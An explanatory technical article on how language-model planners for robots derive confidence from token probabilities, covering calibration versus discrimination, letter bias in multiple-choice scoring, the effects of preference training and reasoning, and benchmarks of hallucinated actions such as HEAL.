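# Calibrating a language model's confidence for robot planning

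## How a language model plans for a robot and where its confidence comes from

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Roboticists use such models as planners. The planner receives a person's instruction and a description of the scene, and returns the robot's next action, or a list of actions, in words or code. Other software turns that output into movement. This lets people instruct a robot in ordinary language, and the planner can use whatever its training text contained about kitchens, drawers and rotten apples without anyone having to program those facts.

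A planner can produce a wrong action as fluently as a right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with KnowNo, a system that uses the planner's own probabilities to decide when the robot should stop and ask a person. To do this, a robot needs a number from the planner that separates likely success from likely failure. The most readily available number is the probability the model assigned to the text of its own plan.

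### Two bowls and a microwave

An example from the KnowNo work illustrates most of the difficulties. A person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The camera shows both bowls and the microwave, but nothing in the image indicates which bowl the person means. The person means the plastic one but hasn't said so, perhaps because the choice is obvious to a person.

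The metal bowl is the dangerous choice. Metal reflects microwaves, which makes food cook unevenly and may damage the oven, according to *Microwave Ovens*, a consumer page from the US Food and Drug Administration. Ren and colleagues also mention the risk of a fire. Hot food can melt some plastic containers, but this example assumes the plastic bowl is microwave-safe.

The robot can also fail in more ordinary ways, whatever probabilities the planner assigned. It may choose the right bowl and drop it. The vision software may mistake the metal bowl for a plastic one. The microwave door may be shut, and the robot may have no routine for opening it.

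### From instruction to outcome

A chain of separate programs turns a spoken request into a robot's action, such as putting a bowl in the microwave. In the 2023 design, an object detector, a vision model that finds and names the things in a camera image, first produces a list of objects and their positions. Software writes the names into a plain sentence, such as "on the counter there is a plastic bowl, a metal bowl and a microwave". The person's instruction goes underneath, usually after a few worked examples from other scenes. The planner takes all of this as one text and continues it with an action, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". That sentence then goes to a skill, a low-level routine or learned policy that can carry out one kind of action. The skill moves the arm, and the result may or may not be what the person wanted.

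An error can enter at any step. On a table of toy food, the detector that Ren and colleagues used had trouble telling peanut butter from a meat patty because both are dark, so the researchers kept the two out of the same scene. Their kitchen robot used a learned policy for most picking and placing, but for the harder microwave task they assumed that the bowls' locations were known and scripted the arm's movements. The microwave trials therefore test whether the robot chooses the right bowl much more than whether it can find and carry one.

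In the kitchen trials, when the robot always took its highest-scoring option and never asked for help, it had a correct plan 62% of the time but completed the task only 51% of the time. So in roughly one trial in ten, it failed the task despite having a correct plan.

Many planners are now vision-language models, which take images as well as text, so the camera picture can go straight into the planner. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid working in a kitchen for which it had no specific training data. Its planner is GPT Astra, a vision-language model from OpenAI. The robot first explores the room and stores images and a map. The planner then calls skills from a small library: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, and pick from a drawer. Each skill returns its result to the planner, which can then change its next decision. When asked to fetch some forgotten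 medicine that was out of view, the robot used its stored images to locate the right drawer, took the medicine out and handed it over.

Google DeepMind sells a planner of the same general type to robot developers. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows it directing Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a popcorn snack in response to a natural-language command. The model takes in text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, according to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026). To move the robot, developers connect the planner to the robot's existing control software or to a vision-language-action model, which outputs motor commands directly.

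Feeding images directly to the planner removes a step that engineers could check for mistakes. In the older design, an engineer could read the list of objects and notice that it described the metal bowl as plastic. A vision-language planner may not produce such a list, and it can write the same sentence whether it misread the image or misunderstood the request.

### Why the number matters in practice

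A person can delete a chatbot's wrong sentence but can't undo a robot's mistake of running a microwave with a metal bowl inside. The robot can check with a person before acting, but checking every step would save nobody any work. In one configuration that Ren and colleagues tried on a food-sorting arm, the planner asked for help at 87% of its steps, which they describe as "grossly over-conservative". People also can't leave the robot unsupervised indefinitely. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports no evidence in the literature of robots that work unattended for sustained periods across a broad, validated range of tasks. In its model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to use the planner for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. The company has also begun to test when planners ask for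 help. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announces a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a planner can predict that a task is possible and whether it requests human intervention when uncertain.

### Tokens, probabilities and sentences

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other tokens lower probabilities. To generate text, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A planner generates its action sentence this way, one token at a time.

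The probability of a whole sentence follows from the chain rule of probability, or product rule. For a sentence of tokens w₁ to wₙ that continues a prompt x,

$$p(w_1 \ldots w_n \mid x) = p(w_1 \mid x) \times p(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \times \cdots \times p(w_n \mid x, w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

Each factor is a next-token probability, the probability of one token given everything before it. In the example below, the sentence is "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", each word counts as one token, and the prompt contains the instruction and the list of objects. The probabilities are made up.

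| Token | Probability, given the text before it | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| put | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| the | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| plastic | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| bowl | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| in | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| the | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| microwave | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Whole sentence | 0.46 (product) | −0.78 (sum) |

The right-hand column lists the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Software stores and combines these logarithms because a product of many probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, shrinks until the computer can no longer represent it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*). Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and avoids this problem. The exponential of the sum, here exp(−0.78), gives the product, 0.46. The closer a token's log-probability is to zero, the more likely the token is.

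Most of the sentence's improbability comes from its third token, which distinguishes the two bowls. If the model gives "metal" a probability of 0.30 at that point and all the other numbers stay the same, the sentence about the metal bowl has a probability of 0.23, half the original sentence's 0.46. The other six tokens are mostly a matter of phrasing, but they count equally in the product. If the planner added "oven" after "microwave", with probability 0.20, the original sentence's probability would fall from 0.46 to 0.09, even though the action and the bowl would be the same. Ren and colleagues call the raw sentence probability a rather poor score because it depends heavily on how many tokens the sentence has.

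People still use token and sequence probabilities to measure confidence because they take no extra computation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that these probabilities are the only confidence signal built into a language model. The model states its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure", only if someone prompts it to.

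### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever the source of the number, there are two different things to want from it. One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. If a planner attaches 0.8 to a large batch of actions and 80% of them succeed, it is calibrated at that level; if only half succeed, it is overconfident. Calibration belongs to a batch of cases. A single attempt either succeeds or fails, and no single attempt can show that 0.8 was the right figure. (Ren and colleagues use the phrase "calibrated confidence" for something else, namely that the robot asks for enough help to reach a success rate its user has chosen.)

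A planner's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding when a robot should ask for help. If a robot acting alone would complete 70 of 100 kitchen requests, a planner that reports 0.7 before every request is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note of any predictor that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. But because the plain request for an apple and the ambiguous request about the bowl both get 0.7, no threshold makes the robot ask only about the bowl. If the owner tells the robot to act whenever its confidence is at least 0.6, it never asks, and 30 tasks fail. With a threshold of 0.8, it asks about all 100 requests.

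This planner lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to rank successful attempts above failed ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) draw the same contrast between calibration and discrimination in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using the example of a constant confidence of 0.6, which can be perfectly calibrated but has no discriminative power.

Suppose a second planner faces the same 100 requests. It gives 0.9 to 60 of them, of which 54 would succeed, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 would succeed. This planner is also calibrated, and its average is still 70%, but its confidence can now help the robot decide when to ask. If the robot acts on the first group and asks about the second, it fails 6 times when acting without asking, compared with 30 times if it acted on every request. It has to ask 40 questions, 16 of them unnecessary because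 the plan would have succeeded anyway.

A planner can also discriminate well without being calibrated. A third planner might report 0.99 before every success and 0.95 before every failure. It ranks the actions perfectly, but its numbers are badly wrong because the actions rated 0.95 never work. An owner who trusted those numbers would let the robot act every time. A threshold of 0.97 would catch all 30 failures, but nobody could work that out from the planner's output alone. Someone has to run the robot, or at least label past cases, to find which scores separate right choices from wrong ones. KnowNo sets its threshold from labelled cases, using a statistical method called conformal prediction.

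Real scores fall somewhere between the constant planner and the flawless ranking, and good calibration alone gives little idea of where. Yona and colleagues simulated a question-answering model that was wrong 25% of the time and had well-calibrated confidence. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, they also had to discard 52% of its correct answers. To get the same reduction in errors, a robot with a score no sharper than that would have to ask its owner for help in about half of the cases where it would have acted correctly anyway.

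## What the number should predict, and why a next-token probability predicts something else

A confidence of 0.8 means little unless we specify the event it predicts. If a user wants hot food and there are two bowls on the counter, the event could be that the planner picked the plastic bowl, or that the arm set a bowl down inside the oven without dropping it. Neither is enough on its own for the user, who cares about task success. Task success means that the robot reached the goal the user had in mind, and someone has to check this by observing the outcome in the world.

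### Intent, scene and execution

For the robot to succeed, its action has to match what the user wants, the scene has to be as the planner's input describes it, and the skill has to carry the action out. Write x for all the information the robot has when it decides. The product rule, which also gives the probability of a sentence, then gives

$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = P(\text{intent} \mid x) \times P(\text{scene} \mid \text{intent}, x) \times P(\text{execution} \mid \text{intent}, \text{scene}, x)$$

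The execution term is the chance that the skill works when the action is right and the description is accurate, which can differ from the skill's overall success rate. For instance, poor light on a crowded counter can make the detector and the gripper fail together, so multiplying three rates measured separately, without these conditions, can give the wrong answer. The product also leaves out some lucky successes. If the detector swaps the labels on the two bowls and the planner wrongly asks for the metal one, the arm puts the plastic bowl in the microwave and the user is satisfied.

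KnowNo's kitchen trials give real values for two of the terms. When the robot could ask a person for help, it had a correct plan in 87% of trials, and Ren and colleagues put the success rate of the low-level skills at about 86%. The product is 0.75, close to the task success of 0.76 they measured. Some agreement is expected because the 86% comes from the same kitchen experiments, but skill failures do explain the eleven-point gap between correct plans and completed tasks, since the arm sometimes failed when the plan was right. The scene term is left out because the researchers describe no object detector for the kitchen, and their guarantee assumes that the text lists the objects correctly.

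On their food-sorting arm, 76% of plans were correct and 74% of tasks were completed. The pick-and-place routine failed once in 50 trials. The researchers had helped it by sticking clear tape on items such as the donut and the waffle to give the suction gripper a smooth surface. A planner whose confidence exactly matched the correctness of its plans would have overstated task success by two points on the sorting arm and by eleven in the kitchen, with nothing in its output to show the difference.

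Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that tools and environments add uncertainty that "no amount of introspection on the model can estimate". Someone can measure how often a gripper drops bowls and put the figure in the prompt. Without such evidence, a planner's own probabilities could plausibly estimate only one of the three terms, intent, and they do even that indirectly.

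### A forecast about text

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which produces what the field calls a base model. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss on each token that actually came next,

$$-\log p(w_i \mid x, w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

which is small when the model gave that token a high probability. If 30% of the texts that begin a certain way go on with "metal", the model gets its lowest average loss by giving "metal" a probability of 0.30. So the number is a forecast about text. Anyone who wants the probability that some event holds has to convert the token probabilities into it, as *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) points out.

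Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts for which simple arithmetic gives the true odds, such as an instruction to roll a six-sided die. Both models always returned a possible outcome, but the probabilities they assigned to the outcomes consistently differed from the true odds, with or without a cue in the prompt such as the word "fair".

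One of KnowNo's kitchen scenes shows how this can mislead a robot. A Sprite, a bag of kettle chips and a Coke were on the counter, and the person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer. The kitchen had a top drawer and a middle drawer. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask. The person did mean the top drawer, but nothing in the prompt indicated that, and Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. For such ambiguous instructions, they drew the user's goal evenly from the possible ones, so the right confidence in the top drawer was at most 0.5.

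A language model's predictions about text do carry a lot of information about the world. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested three models of seven billion parameters each, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on pairs of sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They counted how often the sensible sentence had the higher log-probability. It did in 93% to 97% of pairs like this one, where the reversed sentence describes something impossible, and in 71% to 82% of pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and its reverse, which is merely unusual. People did better overall. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changed these results little.

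Those are good results for a score that nobody designed to measure plausibility, but the test conditions were favourable. Most of the pairs use the same words in a different order, which holds word frequency and sentence length nearly constant, and a planner's candidate actions differ in both. Kauf and colleagues also mention reporting bias, the tendency of people to write down what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows. This skews how often things appear in text relative to how often they happen.

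### Right about kitchens, wrong about this one

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a theoretical reason to expect a base model's probabilities to be calibrated on answers as well as on tokens. If a model is 70% confident on a large group of questions but gets only 60% of them right, taking some probability away from every wording of the favoured answer whenever the confidence is 70% would lower its loss. Training is meant to lower the loss, so it should already have made such an easy adjustment. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. It assumes that training finds the easy adjustments, and supports this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

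The argument also requires that the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first word. This is easier for a question about the capital of France than for one that needs a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared the share of responses in the largest group with how often that group was right. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest.

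A model can still be calibrated across many cases and badly wrong for some of them. If a thousand kitchens each have a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, and 900 of the owners mean the plastic one when they say "the bowl", then a confidence of 0.9 in the plastic bowl is calibrated across those kitchens. But a robot working in a household where the plastic bowl belongs to the dog would have 0.9 confidence in the wrong bowl every time. A better camera wouldn't help, because nothing visible on the counter shows that the bowl is the dog's.

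General plausibility has the same limit. Most milk belongs in the fridge, and a sentence saying so stays just as probable when the carton on this counter has gone sour and the owner wants it thrown out. The probabilities can shift if the prompt mentions the sour smell. Otherwise, they reflect what usually follows such a request in text.

Errors in the description work in a similar way. If the detector calls the metal bowl plastic, the planner receives the same text as it would for a real plastic bowl, so it produces the same probabilities. If such mistakes spoil one in twenty of the scenes that produce this text, at most 95% of those scenes can end in success, whatever the planner does and however high its probability. A vision-language planner also receives the image, so a blurred or reflective bowl can in principle lower its probability for "plastic", but it still has no evidence about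 the contents of a closed drawer or the grip of the robot's hand.

### One action, many sentences

Even when the text makes clear which action is right, the probability of the sentence describing that action can be a poor score, because it falls with almost every added token. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an action of five tokens scores 0.33 and an action of twelve tokens scores 0.07. The shorter action scores almost five times higher because of its length alone, regardless of what the user asked for.

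A common fix is to average the log-probabilities instead of adding them. The usual form of this score is perplexity, the exponential of the negative average, and a lower perplexity means a more probable text. Both sentences above then have a perplexity of 1.25, or 0.8 per token. But averaging also shrinks the difference between options. In the two-bowl example, the sentence about the plastic bowl was twice as probable as the one about the metal bowl. Per token, they score 0.89 and 0.81, because the average includes six tokens that have no bearing on the choice and only one that decides it. A planner can also raise its average by adding predictable words at the end.

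Different wordings of the same action cause another problem. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) uses the question of what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "whirlpool bath", "coffee cup", "cup" and "puddle". The sensible choice is the whirlpool bath. But a language model that scores each option as text spreads its probability over every string it could produce, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. This leaves little for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can win. Similarly, GPT-3 scored "USA" higher than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scored "Canada" higher once the researchers changed "USA" to "U.S. of A."

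A planner can make this mistake with the bowls. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the model assigns 60% probability to the plastic bowl and 40% to the metal one.

| Bowl | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic | put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.25 |
| Plastic | microwave the plastic bowl | 0.20 |
| Plastic | heat the food in the plastic bowl | 0.15 |
| Metal | put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 |
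| Metal | microwave the metal bowl | 0.05 |

If the robot takes the most probable single sentence, it puts the metal bowl in the microwave, even though the model as a whole favours plastic. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the amount of competition. For each listed option ℓ, let G be the set of all wordings with the same meaning, including ℓ itself. Then

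$$\text{competition} = \sum_{\ell} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

Suppose the list contains only the two sentences that begin with "put". The competition is (0.60 − 0.25) + (0.40 − 0.35) = 0.40. According to the same work, competition can't change the choice if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. Here the probability outside the list is 0.40 and the gap is only 0.10, so competition can change the choice.

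Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by the probability it would have after a neutral opening, which cancels the penalty for rare phrases. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33% to 58%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a passage, accuracy fell from 58% to 54%. The ratio can rank actions, but it can exceed 1, so it isn't the probability that an action is right.

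Ren and colleagues tested how much such scores hurt a robot's performance in a simulation where an arm moves blocks and bowls around a table. They scored the same list of candidate actions from the planner by the probability of each option's letter, by the probability of the whole sentence, and by perplexity. For each score, they used conformal prediction to set the threshold for asking for help, with a target success rate of 85%. The instructions were ambiguous about an attribute (a bowl called a "receptacle"), a position ("next to the green bowl") or a number ("a few blocks").

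| Ambiguity | Variance of option length | Help rate, letters | Help rate, sentence probability | Help rate, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Position | 2.81 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Number | 8.51 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When numbers were ambiguous, the robot asked for help in every case using either sentence score, and in 79% of cases using letters. Its questions were also less useful with the sentence scores, which left about four of the five options open on average, while the letters left about two. Options about numbers vary most in length, because "yellow bowl and blue bowl and green bowl" takes many more tokens than "yellow bowl and blue bowl", and the gap between the sentence scores and the letters was largest there. But the three settings also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that length was the cause. Perplexity corrects for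 length and did no better than the raw product, so something besides length must also matter. The researchers suggest that the multiple-choice format itself makes the model's confidence more accurate.

### Letters in place of sentences

In multiple-choice scoring, every option is one letter, so its wording and length no longer enter the product. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for this approach. It reports that Anthropic's larger base models of the time, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of lettered questions, including LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for the models, and TruthfulQA, a somewhat adversarial set. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The prompt had to list the options before the model chose, because otherwise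 paraphrases of each answer would compete again.

LogiQA questions have the same answers for everyone, but which bowl is meant depends on the user, so good calibration on LogiQA doesn't guarantee good calibration on that question. The probabilities of the option letters are also relative, because software usually rescales them to sum to 1 even if every option is bad. KnowNo guards against this by adding "an option not listed here" to each list. But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of their questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. If planners do the same, they will tend to give too much confidence to bad plans when they have failed to list a good one.

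The option letters also bias a model's choice. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues studied 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). On questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. When the researchers moved every correct answer to A, the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 68%, and when they moved them all to D, it fell to 41%. This bias came mostly from the letter tokens and less from the order of the options, since it shrank sharply for most models when the researchers removed the letters. Neither telling GPT-3.5 that the order was random nor asking it to think step by step helped.

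*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows how an option's position can change the probabilities for a single question. A small model, Phi-3-mini, has to choose the type of energy that a radiator gives off. When "heat" is option A, the model picks it. When "heat" is option B, C or D, the model still picks A, whichever wrong answer is there. In those three orders, "heat" gets 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, and option A gets the rest. "Heat" has the highest average probability across all four orders, because each wrong answer benefits from being option A only once.

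Averaging over orders in this way is a standard correction, and it needs one run of the model per option. Zheng and colleagues offer a correction that needs fewer runs. They treat the observed probability of an option as proportional to the probability the model tends to give its letter, whatever the content, multiplied by the probability it gives the content. They estimate the letter probabilities by reordering the options in a small sample of questions, then divide by them on the remaining questions. If a model tends to give A 0.6 and B 0.4 regardless of content, and gives each 0.5 on some question, dividing and rescaling yields corrected probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

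Letter bias has made a robot planner ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues ran their kitchen scenarios with GPT-3.5, the model favoured options D and E over A and B. KnowNo still reached its target for correct plans, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2. The researchers had shuffled the options, which keeps the bias from favouring the same kind of action every time but doesn't remove it from any single question.

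Newer models show less of this bias. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude answered 29,580 questions about escalation, each with five options in random order. It chose A 22.1% of the time and every other letter between 18.8% and 20.0%, while a model unaffected by order would choose each 20% of the time. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, also reports that the bias is smaller in frontier models but still present. These figures measure how often models choose each option, but a robot applies its threshold to probabilities. A bias of a few percentage points is harmless when one option has a probability of 0.95, but in the cases that matter most, when two options are close, it can determine whether the robot asks.

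A planner that writes its own options may also favour certain letters for the best one. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found this bias in models that compose multiple-choice questions. Llama models favoured A for the right answer, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and nearly all of them used D too rarely. If a planner puts the best action at A and also prefers A when it chooses, its confidence will look better than it is until the options are reordered. This is a good reason to shuffle the options between writing and scoring, as KnowNo does.

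### Training after the base model, and reasoning before the answer

Hardly anyone uses a base model as a planner. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to produce responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. The argument that low loss leads to calibration applies only to training on the loss described above. A model trained for reward does best by always producing the response people prefer, even when a calibrated model would give that response a probability of 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version further trained only on examples of good responses were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also gone through preference training was clearly worse.

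In 2022 this looked like a small problem. Kadavath and colleagues found that preference training made their model's probabilities too extreme, but that a single temperature adjustment largely fixed its calibration on three different sets of questions. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. They used T = 2.5, which turns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 into about 0.76 and 0.24. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that this adjustment can't fix.

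Results from more recent models partly support that. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on questions with lettered answers. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct, so their confidence barely changed between questions. Mistral's models were an exception. Adjusting the temperature can turn a constant 0.99 into a constant 0.8, but the resulting planner is still like the one that reports 0.7 before every request. Müller and colleagues point out that standard summaries of calibration can miss this lack of variation.

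Reasoning models write a long passage of working before they answer, and many planners now do the same. The probability of the final letter then depends on the question and on the reasoning that came before it. Write r for one possible passage of reasoning. The model's overall probability for an answer is an average over all such passages,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x) \, P(\text{answer} \mid x, r)$$

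while the number next to the final letter is P(answer | x, r) for the one passage that the model happened to write. Suppose 60% of the possible passages end in favour of the plastic bowl and 40% in favour of the metal one, and that the model always follows its own conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability for plastic is about 0.60. Anyone who reads the letter's probability after a single run sees 0.99, and in two runs out of five it is 0.99 for the metal bowl.

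Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models more than 15,000 questions on 57 subjects, once for a direct answer and once with reasoning first. Reasoning improved accuracy, but it also raised the probability of the chosen letter, and more so for wrong answers than for right ones. For Llama 3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.11 to 0.28. For GPT-4o it shrank slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, partly because reasoning changed some of its answers. On the questions where each model gave the same answer both ways, the gap grew for all seven. In one example, the model's confidence in its answer rose by about ten percentage points after flawed reasoning that added nothing useful.

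All seven are ordinary chat models prompted to think step by step. Models trained to reason don't all behave alike. Müller and colleagues found that the letter probabilities of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral concentrated on one option because these models settled on an answer early in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options at length and were calibrated as well as their base models or better. The difference matches the provider more closely than the model's size or design, so training is the most likely cause, though the researchers couldn't inspect the training to confirm this. They tested only models with public weights, so their results don't show how a proprietary planner, such as the GPT Astra model on the HomeBody humanoid, would behave.

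A model whose letter probabilities have collapsed may still have usable information about its chance of being right. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning models stated their confidence in words with better calibration than comparable non-reasoning models in 33 of 36 comparisons. Among the models Müller and colleagues tested, the gpt-oss family showed the clearest improvement in stated confidence on difficult science questions, even though its letter probabilities had collapsed.

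## Finding actions that the scene does not support

Suppose a person asks a robot to heat some soup in the microwave, but the kitchen has no microwave. A planner may still propose "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" because the instruction mentions one. This is a hallucinated action, meaning one that relies on an object, state or ability that the robot's perception does not support. A robot that acts on it may search for the microwave or try to press buttons that aren't there.

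### What can be missing

The simplest case is a plan that uses an object missing from the scene. An object can also be in the wrong state, as when the microwave door is shut and the plan puts the bowl inside without opening it. Or the robot may lack a needed ability. It may have no routine for opening doors, or it may have only a camera and a gripper when someone asks whether the milk smells off.

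In the fourth case, the perception system misreads an object. If the detector labels a metal bowl as plastic, the plan agrees with the list of objects but is still wrong. A program that compares the plan with the list will find an invented microwave, but the robot has to inspect the bowl again to find the wrong label.

A list of objects also leaves out how they relate to each other. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) gives the example of an instruction about a refrigerator in a bedroom. The home has a refrigerator and a bedroom, so both names pass the check, but the refrigerator is in another room.

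An ambiguous instruction is different from one that the scene does not support. If there are two bowls on the counter and a working microwave, "put the bowl in the microwave" could mean either of two actions. The robot can carry out both, so it only needs to ask which bowl the person means. If there is no microwave, asking doesn't help, because the robot can't carry out the instruction with either bowl.

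Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply the term to motor commands that violate physical constraints. The actions discussed here are those a planner proposes in words or symbols, before any motor command exists.

### HEAL: making the task and the scene disagree

In *HEAL* (2025), Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues tried to provoke hallucinated actions and count them. They gave 12 language models household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contained a task description and a text list of the objects in the scene, with each object's current and possible states. The model had to return a goal in symbolic notation, which could state, for example, that the soap is inside the washing machine and the washing machine is on.

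The researchers created four kinds of mismatch between the task and the scene, which gave 2,574 prompts. In 438 of them, GPT-4o added mentions of up to three household objects that were not in the scene to the instruction without changing the task, for example by telling the robot not to bump into a printer. In 1,260, the researchers deleted from the scene an object needed for the task. In another 438, they replaced the object names in the scene with synonyms, such as "washer" for "washing machine". In the last 438, they replaced the scene's objects with those of an unrelated scene, so nothing needed for the task was there.

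They used two measures, both borrowed from research on image captions. The first, CHAIR, is the share of the objects mentioned in the output that aren't in the scene:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

The second, POPE, starts from a list of objects known to be absent and calculates the share of them that the output mentions. If a goal mentions a washing machine, soap, a basket and a jacket, and only the washing machine is missing from the scene, CHAIR is 25% and POPE is 100%. Neither score measures the share of tasks that went wrong.

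The table gives CHAIR for objects in VirtualHome, in per cent.

| Model | Original prompts | Absent object added to task | Needed object removed | Synonyms in scene | All needed objects absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
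| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |

Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst in the condition shown in the last column. By the second measure, GPT-4o's goals in that condition mentioned 61% of the absent objects in question, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's mentioned 20%. Rates in BEHAVIOR were mostly lower. Its instructions state which object goes where, while a VirtualHome task such as writing an email doesn't mention the computer and keyboard, so the model has to add them.

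The errors in these columns aren't equally serious for a robot. In the synonym condition, a model counts as hallucinating if it writes "bucket" where the scene has "pail". A skill that looks up objects by name would fail on this, but a list of synonyms would fix it. In the first condition, one of the goals counted against a model was that the robot should not touch the printer. The room had no printer, so that goal was already met. The two conditions with missing objects come closest to the microwave problem.

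When everything it needed was absent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did about twice as badly with thinking as without it. The written reasoning of two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 suggests how this can happen. They identified the washing machine as missing from the list, inferred from the task that there must be one, and put it in the goal. Thinking helped Gemini with synonyms, so the effect depends on the kind of mismatch.

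Models hallucinated somewhat less when given both an image and a text description than when given only one. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three small vision-language models, using only the prompts that added an absent object to the task. By the second measure, hallucination rates across the three models were 32% to 47% with the image alone, 30% to 41% with the text alone, and 24% to 36% with both.

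They also asked three small models to correct themselves. When all the needed objects were absent, the models' first goals mentioned 66% to 71% of the absent objects. Telling the models only that their answer was inconsistent with the scene reduced this to between 55% and 61%. Naming the absent objects reduced it to between 25% and 42%, so the models often kept an object in the goal after being told it wasn't there. A program can name the absent objects only if it has already compared the goal with the scene, and it could then stop the robot instead.

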